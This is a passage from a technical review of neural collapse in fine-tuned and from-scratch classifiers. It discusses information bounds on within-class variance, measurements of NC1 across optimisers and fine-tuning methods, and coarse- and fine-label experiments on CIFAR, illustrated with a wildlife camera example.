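
which is the normalised within-class variance divided by $2s^2$.

The proof is short. Among pictures with the same label, $Z$ varies because the pictures differ and because of the noise. The information is the entropy of $Z$ within the class minus the entropy of the noise alone. For a given covariance, no distribution has more entropy than a Gaussian, so the information is at most

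$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y\log\det\!\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\frac{\Sigma_Y}{s^2}\Big),$$

where $\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance of $\tilde h$ within class $Y$. Replacing each $\log(1+a)$ by the larger number $a$ gives the theorem. The replacement costs little when the variance is small compared with the noise and a lot when it is large.

In the four-point example, the within-class variance is 0.01 and the longest representation has length 1.005, so the normalised variance is about 0.0099. The best way to guess day or night is to use the sign of the height. This guess is right with probability of about $\Phi(0.1/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

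| Noise $s$ | Day or night: accuracy | Deer or fox: accuracy | Information about day or night (nats) | Bound (nats) | Log-determinant bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 54% | 84% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

At noise of 0.1, the species is still perfectly readable, but about half the information about the time of day is lost. At noise of 1, nobody can extract more than 0.005 nats about anything except the species. This limit covers even properties no one has thought to test for, so the theorem is the best formal support so far for the erasure reading.

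The bound of 50 nats in the first row is far above the 0.69 nats carried by the distinction between day and night, but the same variance could carry much more than that distinction does. Suppose the variance of 0.01 came from a hundred independent yes-or-no properties, each with its own direction and a height of 0.01. At noise of 0.01, each property could be read with 84% accuracy, and together they would carry more than 30 nats.

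However, high variance doesn't guarantee useful information. If the height encoded random camera sensor noise instead of the time of day, the variance and the bound would be the same. A loose cluster may contain subclasses, but confirming that requires a separate check.

A rare subclass can also remain easy to read when variance is low, and therefore when NC1 or CDNV is small. Suppose one deer in a thousand is albino, and the network places albino deer a full unit away from the others. They add only about 0.001 to the variance, a tenth of what day and night contribute, yet noise of 0.1 would almost never hide them. The theorem allows this because it limits average information, and a property that is nearly always absent carries little information on average.

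### What acts as noise in practice

Nobody adds Gaussian noise to a fine-tuned classifier before studying it, so $s$ has to stand for something else.

**Finite samples.** Suppose the wildlife group labels $m$ random pictures from each time of day, averages their representations, and assigns new pictures to the nearer average. The true averages are only 0.2 apart, while species spreads the pictures by 1 to either side. If the day sample happens to contain a few more deer than the night sample, the classifier sorts partly by species. In the four-point example, such an imbalance is usually harmless once there are about 5,000 pictures from each time of day, and halving the distance between the averages multiplies this number by sixteen. A linear probe can learn to ignore the species direction and, without noise, needs only one picture at each of the four points.

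Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, prove a general version of this for nearest-mean classifiers. Their error bound has a leading term for the variance along the line between two class means, plus correction terms that grow with the total variance relative to the squared distance between the means and shrink as $m$ grows. A probe therefore needs more data to find a distinction that has shrunk, even if it could still find it with unlimited data.

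**Numerical precision.** Computers round activations. Rounding to multiples of 0.1 would preserve the heights $\pm0.1$, but rounding to multiples of 0.25 would turn both into zero and permanently erase the distinction. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no such collisions in Llama and Qwen language models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their recovery method tolerates any error smaller than half the smallest distance between candidate representations. Ordinary rounding is therefore a weak source of noise unless the clusters are extremely tight.

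**Other features.** The direction that encodes day and night may also respond to fog or background brightness. If these shift the height at random by about 0.1, a probe that reads only that direction is back to 84% accuracy. More data helps only if fog and brightness also affect other directions, which a probe could use to correct for them.

An SAE's reconstruction error can also hide a small signal. Unlike random noise, this error can fall entirely on one weak direction, as it does if the SAE leaves out the height.

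No single value of $s$ covers all of these. Someone with a hundred thousand labelled pictures and a linear probe may be able to recover the time of day from the same representation in which someone with twenty labelled pictures and an SAE can't find it.

### Training pictures and new pictures

The theorem uses the *population* variance, taken over all the deer pictures the network might be given. Researchers usually compute NC1 and CDNV from the training pictures. A flexible network can fit those pictures one by one, so that their representations cluster tightly while those of new deer pictures stay spread out. In that case, the training values exaggerate how much variation the network removes.

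Sakamoto and Sato prove that, with high probability, the two normalised variances differ by at most $O(1/\sqrt{n_c})$, where $n_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$. Quadrupling the data therefore roughly halves the possible gap. But the bound also contains the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, divided by the size of the representations, and this product can be very large in a deep network. With a few hundred trail-camera pictures per species, the bound may be too loose to guarantee anything, so it is safer to measure the variance on held-out pictures.

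In their experiment, the gap opened and then narrowed. They trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits, starting from weights eight times larger than usual. Early on, the network separated the training digits, but new digits of the same class remained widely scattered. By step 100,000, the training digits in each class had clustered almost to a point, the new digits had also drawn together, and test accuracy had reached 88%. Improvement this late, long after a network fits its training data, is called *grokking*.

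Another theorem shows that, under assumptions like those of Jacot and colleagues, including squared error and a very wide first layer, the network fits the training data within a time of order $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The training variance becomes small within a time of order $1/(\lambda\eta)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the second limit is 2,000 times the first, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both are upper limits, and a convolutional network in the same study already had tight clusters when it first fitted its training digits.

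In the four-layer network, estimates of the information beyond the label fell along with the variance, and fell earlier under stronger weight decay. Mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions, as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes, so Sakamoto and Sato first reduced each representation to its four directions of greatest variance. That step would discard a weak distinction, such as day versus night, before the estimate began. A second measure of dependence, based on comparing pairs of examples, showed the same trend without this reduction, but neither measure identifies which distinctions were lost.

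### When discarding variation helps

On the concept reading, much of this loss is desirable. A network that recognises deer should give the same answer at noon and at midnight, and ignoring the light is part of what it has to learn. Sakamoto and Sato's bound on test error seems to support this. Let $a$ be the distance from the class mean to the boundary with a rival class, on the correct side, and $v$ the within-class population variance. The probability that a new picture scores higher for the rival is at most

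$$\frac{v}{v+a^2}.$$

For the deer, $a = 1$ and $v = 0.01$, so the bound is about 1%. Removing the day-night difference lowers it to zero.

But the actual error was already zero. The proof starts from the variance *along the direction that separates the two classes*, which is zero for the deer, and then replaces it with the total variance, which is easier to work with. Removing the height improves the bound without changing any predictions. If half-hidden deer drift towards the foxes, though, pulling them back prevents mistakes.

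Luthra and colleagues base a measure, directional CDNV, on this difference. It divides the variance along the line between two class means by the squared distance between the means, and ignores all other variance. In the four-point example it is zero both for deer against fox and for day against night, although the ordinary CDNV for day against night is 25. The researchers trained four kinds of self-supervised model on a subset of the ImageNet photographs. The directional CDNV fell from roughly 0.5–2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13, while the ordinary CDNV fell only modestly. This shows that a network can separate classes well and keep most of the variation within them, though the result isn't about fine-tuning, because these models were trained without labels.

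The evidence is against the claim that compression is *necessary* for generalisation. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a small noisy network with and without a penalty that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal. Without the penalty, the classes formed tight clusters, test accuracy was 97%, and test loss rose late in training. With it, there were no tight clusters, accuracy was 98%, and test loss didn't rise. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) prove that limiting the information a network retains about its input is one way to control test error, and say that it isn't the only one. In Sakamoto and Sato's four-layer network, accuracy rose as variance fell during training at every weight decay they tried, and both changes came earlier with stronger weight decay. But weight decay affects much else in a network besides cluster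 tightness, so this doesn't show that the tightening caused the improvement.

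## Measurements: how far training and fine-tuning go towards collapse

For their 2020 study, Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers from scratch, all from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. The datasets ranged from MNIST digits to a subset of ImageNet and had classes of roughly equal size. Training lasted 300 or 350 *epochs* (passes through the data) and used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay. Papyan and colleagues defined the terminal phase as starting at the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet). NC1 kept falling well after that point.

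In the original study, the final ratio of within-class to between-class variance differed widely between datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) puts it at about $10^{-4}$ for MNIST and above 1 for ImageNet, the hardest dataset, which kept a lot of variation within its classes.

The ImageNet figure may be inflated, though. NC1 is roughly an average, over the class-mean directions, of within-class variance divided by between-class variance. With 1,000 classes, the means may barely differ in some of those directions, and dividing by a tiny between-class variance makes the average large. Xu and Liu (2023) found such directions in their own ImageNet-trained network (*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*).

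### New images collapse less than training images

Papyan and colleagues computed NC1 on training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured it on test images too. They trained similar networks on five of the same datasets for 80,000 steps and divided the total within-class variance by the variance of the class means. This ratio usually fell close to zero on training images, with exceptions on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and STL-10 (another set of object photographs). It stayed clearly above zero on test images for every combination of network and dataset.

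They also varied the size of the training set, from 12,500 to 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. With more images, the test variance fell and the training variance rose. The wildlife group could therefore get its tightest training clusters from the smallest set of photographs, which is also the set that teaches the network least about deer in general. (Hui and colleagues expect the training variance to reach zero at every size if training continues forever.)

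Xu and Liu report that collapse *does* happen on test images. They use a different measure, the variability collapse index:

$$\text{VCI}=1-\frac{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_T^{+}\Sigma_B)}{\text{rank}(\Sigma_B)},\qquad \Sigma_T=\Sigma_W+\Sigma_B.$$

Xu and Liu's measure is 0 when every representation sits on its class mean and 1 when the class means coincide. It fell during training on both training and test images, for two residual networks and a vision transformer. This is compatible with the result from Hui and colleagues, who call it collapse only if the variance vanishes. Training draws new images of the same class, such as deer, closer together, but not to a single point.

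Xu and Liu also split the within-class variance of a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) into two parts while it trained on ImageNet. The part along the class-mean directions fell steadily, while the part in all other directions kept growing. These are raw variances, so some of the growth may only mean that the representations became longer, and total within-class variance did fall relative to between-class variance. But in a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, this ratio did not fall consistently, although NC1 fell under all three training recipes.

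The number of classes helps explain the difference. With ten classes, NC1 leaves out nearly all of the smaller network's 512 dimensions, whereas 1,000 class means can span 999 of ResNet-50's 2,048. Real networks evidently keep variation that NC1 doesn't measure, like the height in the four-point example. Xu and Liu didn't test whether that variation encodes anything useful.

### Fine-tuning on four standard benchmarks

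All of these networks started from random weights. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured NC1 during fine-tuning because they suspected that collapse explained why retraining only the last layer helps on rare groups. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds (whether a photo shows a land bird or a water bird) and CelebA (whether a celebrity has blond hair). They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained text model, on CivilComments (whether a comment is toxic) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither).

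NC1 dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly flat. It didn't approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of steps, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The pattern was the same for a small vision transformer on the two image datasets. Hill and colleagues concluded that collapse happens after standard fine-tuning, if at all, and abandoned their hypothesis.

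Neural collapse is a claim about the single vector that the classifier reads, but they appear to have measured a longer representation, which affects how well their results test the theory. They give its length as 100,352 for ResNet-50, and as 98,304 or 168,960 for BERT. A ResNet-50 normally averages a 7 × 7 grid of 2,048-number vectors into one vector, which the classifier reads. The stated length is exactly $2{,}048\times7\times7$, so it matches the grid *before* averaging. The BERT lengths are $768\times128$ and $768\times220$, one 768-number vector for every token position, whereas BERT's classifier normally reads only the vector at the first position.

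The difference can matter a great deal or not at all. With two classes, let $d$ be the difference between the class means. NC1 then reduces to

$$\text{NC1}=\frac{2\,d^\top\Sigma_W\,d}{\|d\|^4},$$

so it counts only variation along $d$. If the class means differ by the same vector at all 49 grid positions, measuring along $d$ amounts to averaging first, and the grid and the averaged vector have the same NC1. If the means differ mostly in the centre, where photographers tend to put the bird, a bird near the edge adds to NC1 even when the averaged vector is the same as for a centred bird. For BERT, the measurement includes over a hundred positions that the classifier doesn't read directly. The vector that matters could have tightened more than these curves show.

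The curves are also noisy. The full covariance matrices would have needed 144 to 425 gigabytes of memory, so Hill and colleagues estimated NC1 from random vectors, ten for the image datasets and three for the text datasets. They argue that the relative error shrinks as representations get longer, but this requires the number of non-zero eigenvalues to grow too, and with two classes there is only one. In that case, their variance formula gives a relative standard deviation of at least $\sqrt{2/R}$ for $R$ Gaussian random vectors, which is 45% for ten and 82% for three. Averaging over three training runs reduces this somewhat. Noise of this size could hide a modest decline, but probably not a lasting hundredfold one.

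### Full fine-tuning can go much further

*Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* reports NC1 at the layer just before the classifier for the same pretrained model fine-tuned in different ways. A linear probe leaves the representations unchanged, so its NC1 is that of the pretrained model. Of the other two methods below, one fine-tunes a single middle-to-late layer plus the classifier (6–8% of the parameters), and the other fine-tunes the whole network. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer. All values come from the training images of the new task.

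| Model and task | Linear probe | One layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.81 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 18.40 | 3.44 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, aircraft models | 19.84 | 2.71 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50, textures | 3.54 | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50, pet breeds | 1.49 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| ViT-B/32, aircraft models | 17.90 | 4.75 | 3.33 |
| ViT-B/32, textures | 1.99 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
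| ViT-B/32, pet breeds | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Fine-tuning the whole ResNet-50 reduced NC1 by a factor of 12 to about 300. The vision transformer changed much less, and on textures its NC1 only halved. The claim that fine-tuning collapses representations therefore fits the first row but is a poor description of the second-to-last.

In some cases, further tightening brought little or no gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning the whole ResNet-50 instead of one layer cut NC1 from 3.44 to 0.06, but test accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 79.6%. On pet breeds, the whole-network version had the tightest training clusters but the lowest accuracy, 86.3% compared with 92.0% for one layer. On aircraft models, however, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 83.5%.

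The table has no column for LoRA, a popular method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. There seems to be no published measurement of NC1 for a linear probe, LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same backbone. Given the one-layer results, LoRA would plausibly fall between the other two, but this is a guess because LoRA changes many layers slightly instead of one layer freely.

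### Weight decay, optimiser and classes

NC1 may have levelled off for Hill and colleagues, but fallen so far in the first rows of the table, because weight decay barely shrank the weights in Hill and colleagues' runs. The two studies also differ in datasets, in the vector they measured and in other training settings, so there are other possible causes. Hill and colleagues list AdamW as the optimiser, with an initial step size of $10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$. In the usual implementation, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the product of the two, $10^{-9}$. Their longest listed run has about 170,000 steps, so weight decay shrank the weights by less than 0.02% in total. At the step size and weight decay that Zhu and colleagues started from, the shrinkage per step is 25,000 times larger.

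In most of the theory, weight decay drives the removal of within-class variation, and in these runs it was close to zero. The cross-entropy gradient also shrinks once a network is confident. Given both, one would expect an early drop followed by a plateau.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of these settings, *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*. They trained about 3,900 small image classifiers from scratch, varying the optimiser, step size, momentum and weight decay. Stronger weight decay generally lowered their collapse measures, as did higher momentum under SGD when there was some weight decay. Two runs that differed only in momentum ended with almost the same training loss but clearly different geometry, so a low loss isn't enough to tell how far collapse has gone.

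They also compared two ways of applying weight decay. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step individually, adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately. In one comparison on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), NC1 started at around 7 and ended at 0.05 with SGD, 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW.

AdamW, the standard choice for fine-tuning transformers, doesn't protect the variation within classes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it does not lead to neural collapse. Their conclusion is right for the full set of properties but misleading for the erasure reading, which depends on NC1. For each optimiser, they chose the accurate run whose classifier weights lined up best with the class means. AdamW's run had an NC1 of 0.01, as low as any of the others. It failed on the alignment (NC3) and on a further condition, which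 they call NC0, that the classifier's weight vectors sum to zero.

The number of classes doesn't have a simple effect on collapse. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained plain networks with six hidden layers on squared error. NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100, so representations collapsed further on the dataset with more classes. However, CIFAR-100 also had a tenth as many images per class, and Hui and colleagues found that representations collapse more on smaller training sets.

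Class imbalance probably isn't the main reason for the plateaus that Hill and colleagues found. Three of their datasets are unbalanced (89% of the CivilComments examples are non-toxic), but they also found a plateau on MultiNLI, which has three equal classes.

### Earlier layers

Collapse is strongest near the output. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the second later and less, and the first least. They call this "cascading collapse" and present it as preliminary, since it was unclear whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse fully or level off. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found the same order in their deeper networks. Once training had begun, NC1 was lower in deeper layers, and it fell at every layer as training continued.

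The choice of which layer to fine-tune also affects collapse. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* compared fine-tuning different single layers of a pretrained residual network and found that choosing a layer closer to the output usually made the final representations more collapsed. The layers before the fine-tuned one stay frozen, so their representations don't change. Full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, but an earlier layer is still the better place to look for a distinction that has faded from the last one.

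Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto counted neurons in the last hidden layer that output zero for every training image of a class. On CIFAR-100, their share rose from 20% before training to 56% at the end. On the other three datasets, it ended between 24% and 29%. No probe can recover differences among the training images of that class from such a neuron, although other neurons may still encode them.

They also examined the remaining variation by measuring which neurons rise and fall together within a class. They randomly split each class's images into two halves and compared the correlations. The correlations differed between halves 14 to 242 times as much at the end of training as before it. Correlations don't depend on scale, so this measure picks up even very small variation. The remaining variation may be less orderly than a set of shared features such as "night" or "fawn". But silent neurons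 account for part of the increase, and the study used only one random split per network.

### Telling early tightening from terminal collapse

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the NC1 of the wildlife group's pretrained model on the trail-camera pictures from 4 to 0.8. The plot will look much tidier after this 80% drop, but 0.8 is still far above the values of 0.05 or less that networks reach after long training. Zhao and colleagues point out that no accepted threshold separates collapse from its absence, because the measures never reach exactly zero and their scales vary with the dataset and architecture. They instead use two reference points, the value at initialisation and the lowest value that any comparable run achieves. For fine-tuning, the natural starting value is the pretrained model's NC1 on the same pictures.

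Tracking NC1 during training is more informative than measuring it once at the end. The group should save the model at intervals and note when it first classifies essentially all the training pictures correctly. If NC1 drops mostly before that point and then levels off, as in the runs of Hill and colleagues, the drop is early tightening. If NC1 keeps falling by further factors of ten after that point, the network is in the regime that Papyan and colleagues described. Agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule (NC4) can't distinguish the two cases, because Zhao and colleagues found that it holds whenever training accuracy approaches 100%, regardless of the other measures.

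The group should compute NC1 and CDNV on the vector its classifier takes as input, for held-out pictures as well as training pictures. Training clusters that are a hundred times tighter than held-out ones mostly reflect how closely the network has fitted its training set.

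## Experiments that change the labels: what the clusters follow

In ordinary datasets, the labels match the natural groups of images, so a tight cluster could follow either. Researchers have therefore changed the labels to disagree with the images, trained networks on the altered data, and checked whether the representations follow the labels or the natural groups. Three such changes to CIFAR-10 lead to different predictions.

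| Change to the labels | Clusters if they follow the labels | Clusters if they follow the images |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for every image | 10, each a mixture of everything | 10, one per kind of object |
| Classes merged in pairs | 5 | 10 |
| Each class split at random into two | 20 | 10 |

### Random labels

The random-label design goes back to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which shows that ordinary training can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly even when every training label is random. A network can fit such labels only by memorising each image's label, so it can do no better than guess on new images.

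Zhu and colleagues tested whether networks also collapse when the labels are random by training four-layer fully connected networks and ResNet-18s of various widths on randomly labelled CIFAR-10. Networks wide enough to fit the training set showed neural collapse, and wider networks made fewer training errors and collapsed further. Each cluster contained a random tenth of the images, with airplanes, dogs and trucks mixed together, so tight clusters alone don't show that a network has learned a real concept.

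*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a network is trained on images with random labels, its weights come to align with the directions in which the images vary most. Networks pretrained this way learned new tasks faster than networks trained from scratch, although specialisation in the later layers could hide the benefit. So a network can learn useful things about its inputs even when its last-layer clusters correspond to nothing in them.

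### Ten classes under five labels

With random labels, every cluster contains all ten kinds of object, and the collapse measures don't show whether those kinds remain distinguishable inside it. Yang and colleagues examined this with a less drastic change to the labels. Their dataset, Coarse CIFAR-10, merges the ten classes into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. A ResNet-18 trained on the five labels for about 350 epochs collapsed by the usual measures, with a low NC1 and five class means that nearly formed a simplex.

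They then computed the average squared distance between representations within each original class and between every two original classes. If only the labels mattered, dogs would end up as close to airplanes as to other dogs. During training, dogs first moved closer to other dogs, and dogs and airplanes moved towards each other later. At the end, long after the training error had reached zero, dogs were still closer to other dogs than to airplanes.

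To find out how much of the original classes survived, Yang and colleagues tried to recover them without using the ten labels:

1. They reduced the training representations to two dimensions with t-SNE and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to split each of the five labels into two clusters.
2. They treated the resulting ten clusters as labels and trained a linear probe on the full representations.
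3. They tested the probe on CIFAR-10's test images against the true ten classes, using whichever matching of clusters to class names gave the highest accuracy.

The probe was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the representations had encoded only the five labels, the probe would have had to guess within each pair and scored about 50% at best. The tendency of t-SNE to exaggerate clusters can't explain the result either, because false clusters would have given the probe useless training labels, and it would have failed on the test images.

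Yang and colleagues also trained a network for 1,000 epochs. This shrank the difference between the original classes, but the distances still distinguished them. A t-SNE plot of the airplanes and dogs also still showed two groups, although such a plot can't show how wide the gap was. They found similar results when they paired the classes at random and when they used DenseNet-121, another standard architecture.

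### Random halves of a class

In the reverse experiment, Fine CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues randomly split each class into two labels, making twenty in total. Early in training, the representations moved towards ten clusters, one for each original class. Later they separated into twenty, though the two halves of each class stayed closer to each other than to other classes.

If the cats are randomly split into "cat A" and "cat B", nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two halves, so the network could separate them only by memorising which images belong to each. Someone counting the final clusters would find twenty apparent concepts when there were only ten. Something similar could happen to the wildlife group if two annotators used "fox" and "red fox" interchangeably and training went on long enough.

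In both experiments, the clusters followed the structure of the images first and the labels later. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) found a related order in networks trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels, which learned to distinguish broad categories before specific ones. Random groupings of the same sizes, used as a control, showed no such early advantage. Late in training, the relations between classes faded from the last-layer representations, so a tabby cat was no longer noticeably closer to other cats than to unrelated classes. Stopping training early may therefore leave representations that the natural groups still strongly influence.

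### Where the natural groups merge

The recovery of ten classes from five labels doesn't generalise to every network. When Yang and colleagues trained a VGG network on Coarse CIFAR-10, its representations of dogs moved closer to those of airplanes at almost the same time as to those of other dogs, and ended up nearly as close. They could not explain why. VGG is a standard architecture in this research, and one of the three families in which Papyan and colleagues first described neural collapse. However, Yang and colleagues report only distances for VGG, and a probe might still detect a gap between the classes that is too small to be obvious from those distances. Among the networks that did separate the original classes, the strength of the effect depended on the learning rate and weight decay.

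Labels that group similar classes are a harder test. CIFAR-100 has 20 official superclasses of five classes each, and Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on those 20 labels. In one superclass of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles merged, while buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart. Among the invertebrates, crabs merged with lobsters, and the other three classes remained more distinct. When they instead combined the same 100 classes into 20 random groups, the subclasses were much better separated.

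This evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which can hide real clusters, so it doesn't prove that crabs and lobsters had become inseparable. A linear probe trained on labelled crabs and lobsters would be a better test.

In an earlier study, *Intraclass clustering*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021) trained residual networks on the same superclasses with 192 combinations of settings. They looked for neurons that distinguish one subclass from the rest of its superclass and measured how tightly each subclass clustered within its superclass. In the layer before the classifier, the overall spread within a superclass dropped sharply but the relative separation of its subclasses did not, so each superclass shrank while largely keeping its internal arrangement.

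The separation was very uneven, though. In a network they examined closely, one neuron came to respond to rockets almost as if it had been trained to detect them, but very few other subclasses had such a selective neuron. The study also used a weight decay of at most $4\times10^{-5}$, less than a tenth of the value in Yang and colleagues' main run, so its results are weaker evidence about strongly collapsed networks.

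Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also found that networks that separated the subclasses better tended to classify new images into superclasses more accurately, with an average rank correlation of about 0.7 (1 is perfect agreement). This is evidence against treating complete merging as a sign of a well-learned concept, though it doesn't prove that the separation caused the higher accuracy.

The recovery step in the Coarse CIFAR-10 experiment was also easier than it would be for a real user, because Yang and colleagues knew that each label contained exactly two subclasses, and the subclasses were equally large. K-means returns two clusters when set to two, whether or not the deer pictures divide into two kinds. Real hidden subgroups are harder to find because they may be small and unknown in number.

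### Why gradient descent can keep two clusters apart

Yang and colleagues prove a version of their result for a simple network. The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other, in a space with far more dimensions than there are training examples. Two clusters share one label and two share the other. Gradient descent trains only the network's single hidden layer. After a certain number of steps, two inputs from the same cluster very probably have much closer representations than two inputs from different clusters with the same label.

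The separation starts from the random initial weights. Each neuron begins slightly aligned with some cluster centres and slightly opposed to others. With the activation function in the proof, alignment grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so a neuron with twice the alignment gains four times as much per step. Because the centres are at right angles, learning from one cluster hardly changes a neuron's alignment with another.

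When two clusters share a label, with high probability at least an eighth of the neurons start out aligned with the first cluster and opposed to the second. Such a neuron's response to the first cluster grows faster and faster, while its response to the second can only shrink towards zero. The label constrains only the sum of all the neurons' outputs, so different neurons can supply that sum for each cluster. Inputs from the same cluster stay close together because many examples push the weights towards their shared centre, while only one example pushes them towards its own peculiarities.

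The theorem describes an early stage of training, when the neurons' responses are still small, and it doesn't include weight decay. It helps explain why the ten classes appeared early in Coarse CIFAR-10, but it can't explain why dogs and airplanes were still separate after 1,000 epochs. The theorem by Wu and Mondelli does include weight decay, and it predicts collapse within each label late in training. The remaining gap may therefore mean that collapse was unfinished. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* shows that collapse can be slow. In its simulations on Gaussian clusters, two-layer networks took a very long time to approach collapse when the data was noisy.

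A different assumption about the inputs leads to a different result even without weight decay. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, assume that any two inputs with the same label are positively correlated and any two with different labels are negatively correlated. They prove that, in the limit of training, all representations of a class lie along a single direction. Members of a class can then differ only in the length of their representations, and rescaling every representation to the same length removes that difference. The inputs in Yang and colleagues' theorem don't meet this assumption, because clusters with the same label have centres at right angles.

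The two theorems also differ in activation function and training time, so input similarity may not explain the whole contrast. But Yang and colleagues varied similarity directly in a simulation with eight Gaussian clusters under four labels. Clusters that shared a label had clearly separate representations only if their inputs were different enough. Weight decay did not affect the separation in this simulation, though training lasted only 1,000 steps.

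### Which distinctions are most at risk

In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that also fits the CIFAR results. They grouped cats, dogs, cars and trucks under two labels in different ways. A network can separate animals from vehicles by detecting paws and wheels, without having to distinguish cats from dogs, but it does have to distinguish them to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars.

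They trained small networks on either the four original labels or the two combined ones, and compared their accuracy on the two-label task. The four-label networks never did better than the two-label networks with the natural grouping, but consistently did better with the grouping that mixed the classes most thoroughly. These experiments measured accuracy, not representations, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

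According to this explanation, dogs and airplanes in Coarse CIFAR-10 share few features that distinguish them from cats and ships. The network therefore has to use different features to recognize each, so its representations can keep them apart. Crabs and lobsters both have claws and a hard shell, so the network can use the same features for both.

Even then, the finer distinction can survive. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses a simplified network in which all images of a class share a feature and each subclass adds its own. The shared feature appears in more images, so the neurons that detect it grow faster. With five subclasses of equal size, the neurons for a subclass feature end up roughly five times weaker than those for the shared feature, up to a constant factor, but they do not vanish.

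The distinctions most at risk are therefore probably those between similar subclasses that a network can recognise by the same evidence. Suppose the wildlife group labels both roe deer and red deer as "deer". Legs, ears and body shape identify both, so the labels don't train the network to separate the two species. If the group instead labelled badgers and owls "protected" and foxes and pigeons "unprotected", the network would need different evidence for badgers and owls and would probably continue to separate them. Most labels people use are more like "deer" than "protected", so the 93% recovery is closer to a best case than to what a typical user should expect.

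In all of these experiments, each subclass belonged to a single label. None tested a distinction that occurs within several labels, such as the one between day and night in images of deer and foxes. A network might recognise deer by colour in daylight and by outline in the dark, which would help to preserve the distinction, or it might use the outline at all hours.

### Coarse labels that follow real categories

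Coarse labels can also improve a representation if they follow real categories. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch on ImageNet images with between 2 and 64 labels. To make the labels, they split the images at the median along each of the directions of greatest variance in a pretrained model's representations. Three splits give eight labels. They compared the similarities between objects in each network with a model of human similarity judgments, built from 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three objects.

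The network trained on eight labels agreed with people better than the same architecture trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, and it did so for 82% of 1,854 object concepts. Training on eight handmade labels, one for each combination of natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also gave better agreement than training on the 1,000 classes. Networks trained on labels based on raw pixel values matched recordings from the visual cortex less well than an untrained network did.

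These results support the concept reading for broad categories such as animals, food and vehicles. They are weaker evidence about fine distinctions, because most of the comparisons are between very different objects. A network could match people closely overall and still confuse crabs with lobsters. Mehta and Bonner also used whichever layer matched people best, which may not be the last layer, where collapse is strongest.

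### From training from scratch to fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues trained their networks from random weights, and apparently no one has published a repeat of Coarse CIFAR-10 that fine-tunes a pretrained model. A pretrained model may well separate dogs from airplanes before fine-tuning begins, and Hill and colleagues saw no strong collapse within standard fine-tuning runs. Both points suggest that fine-tuning would preserve differences as large as that between dogs and airplanes at least as well as training from scratch does. They are weaker evidence for crabs and lobsters, which may start out much closer together.

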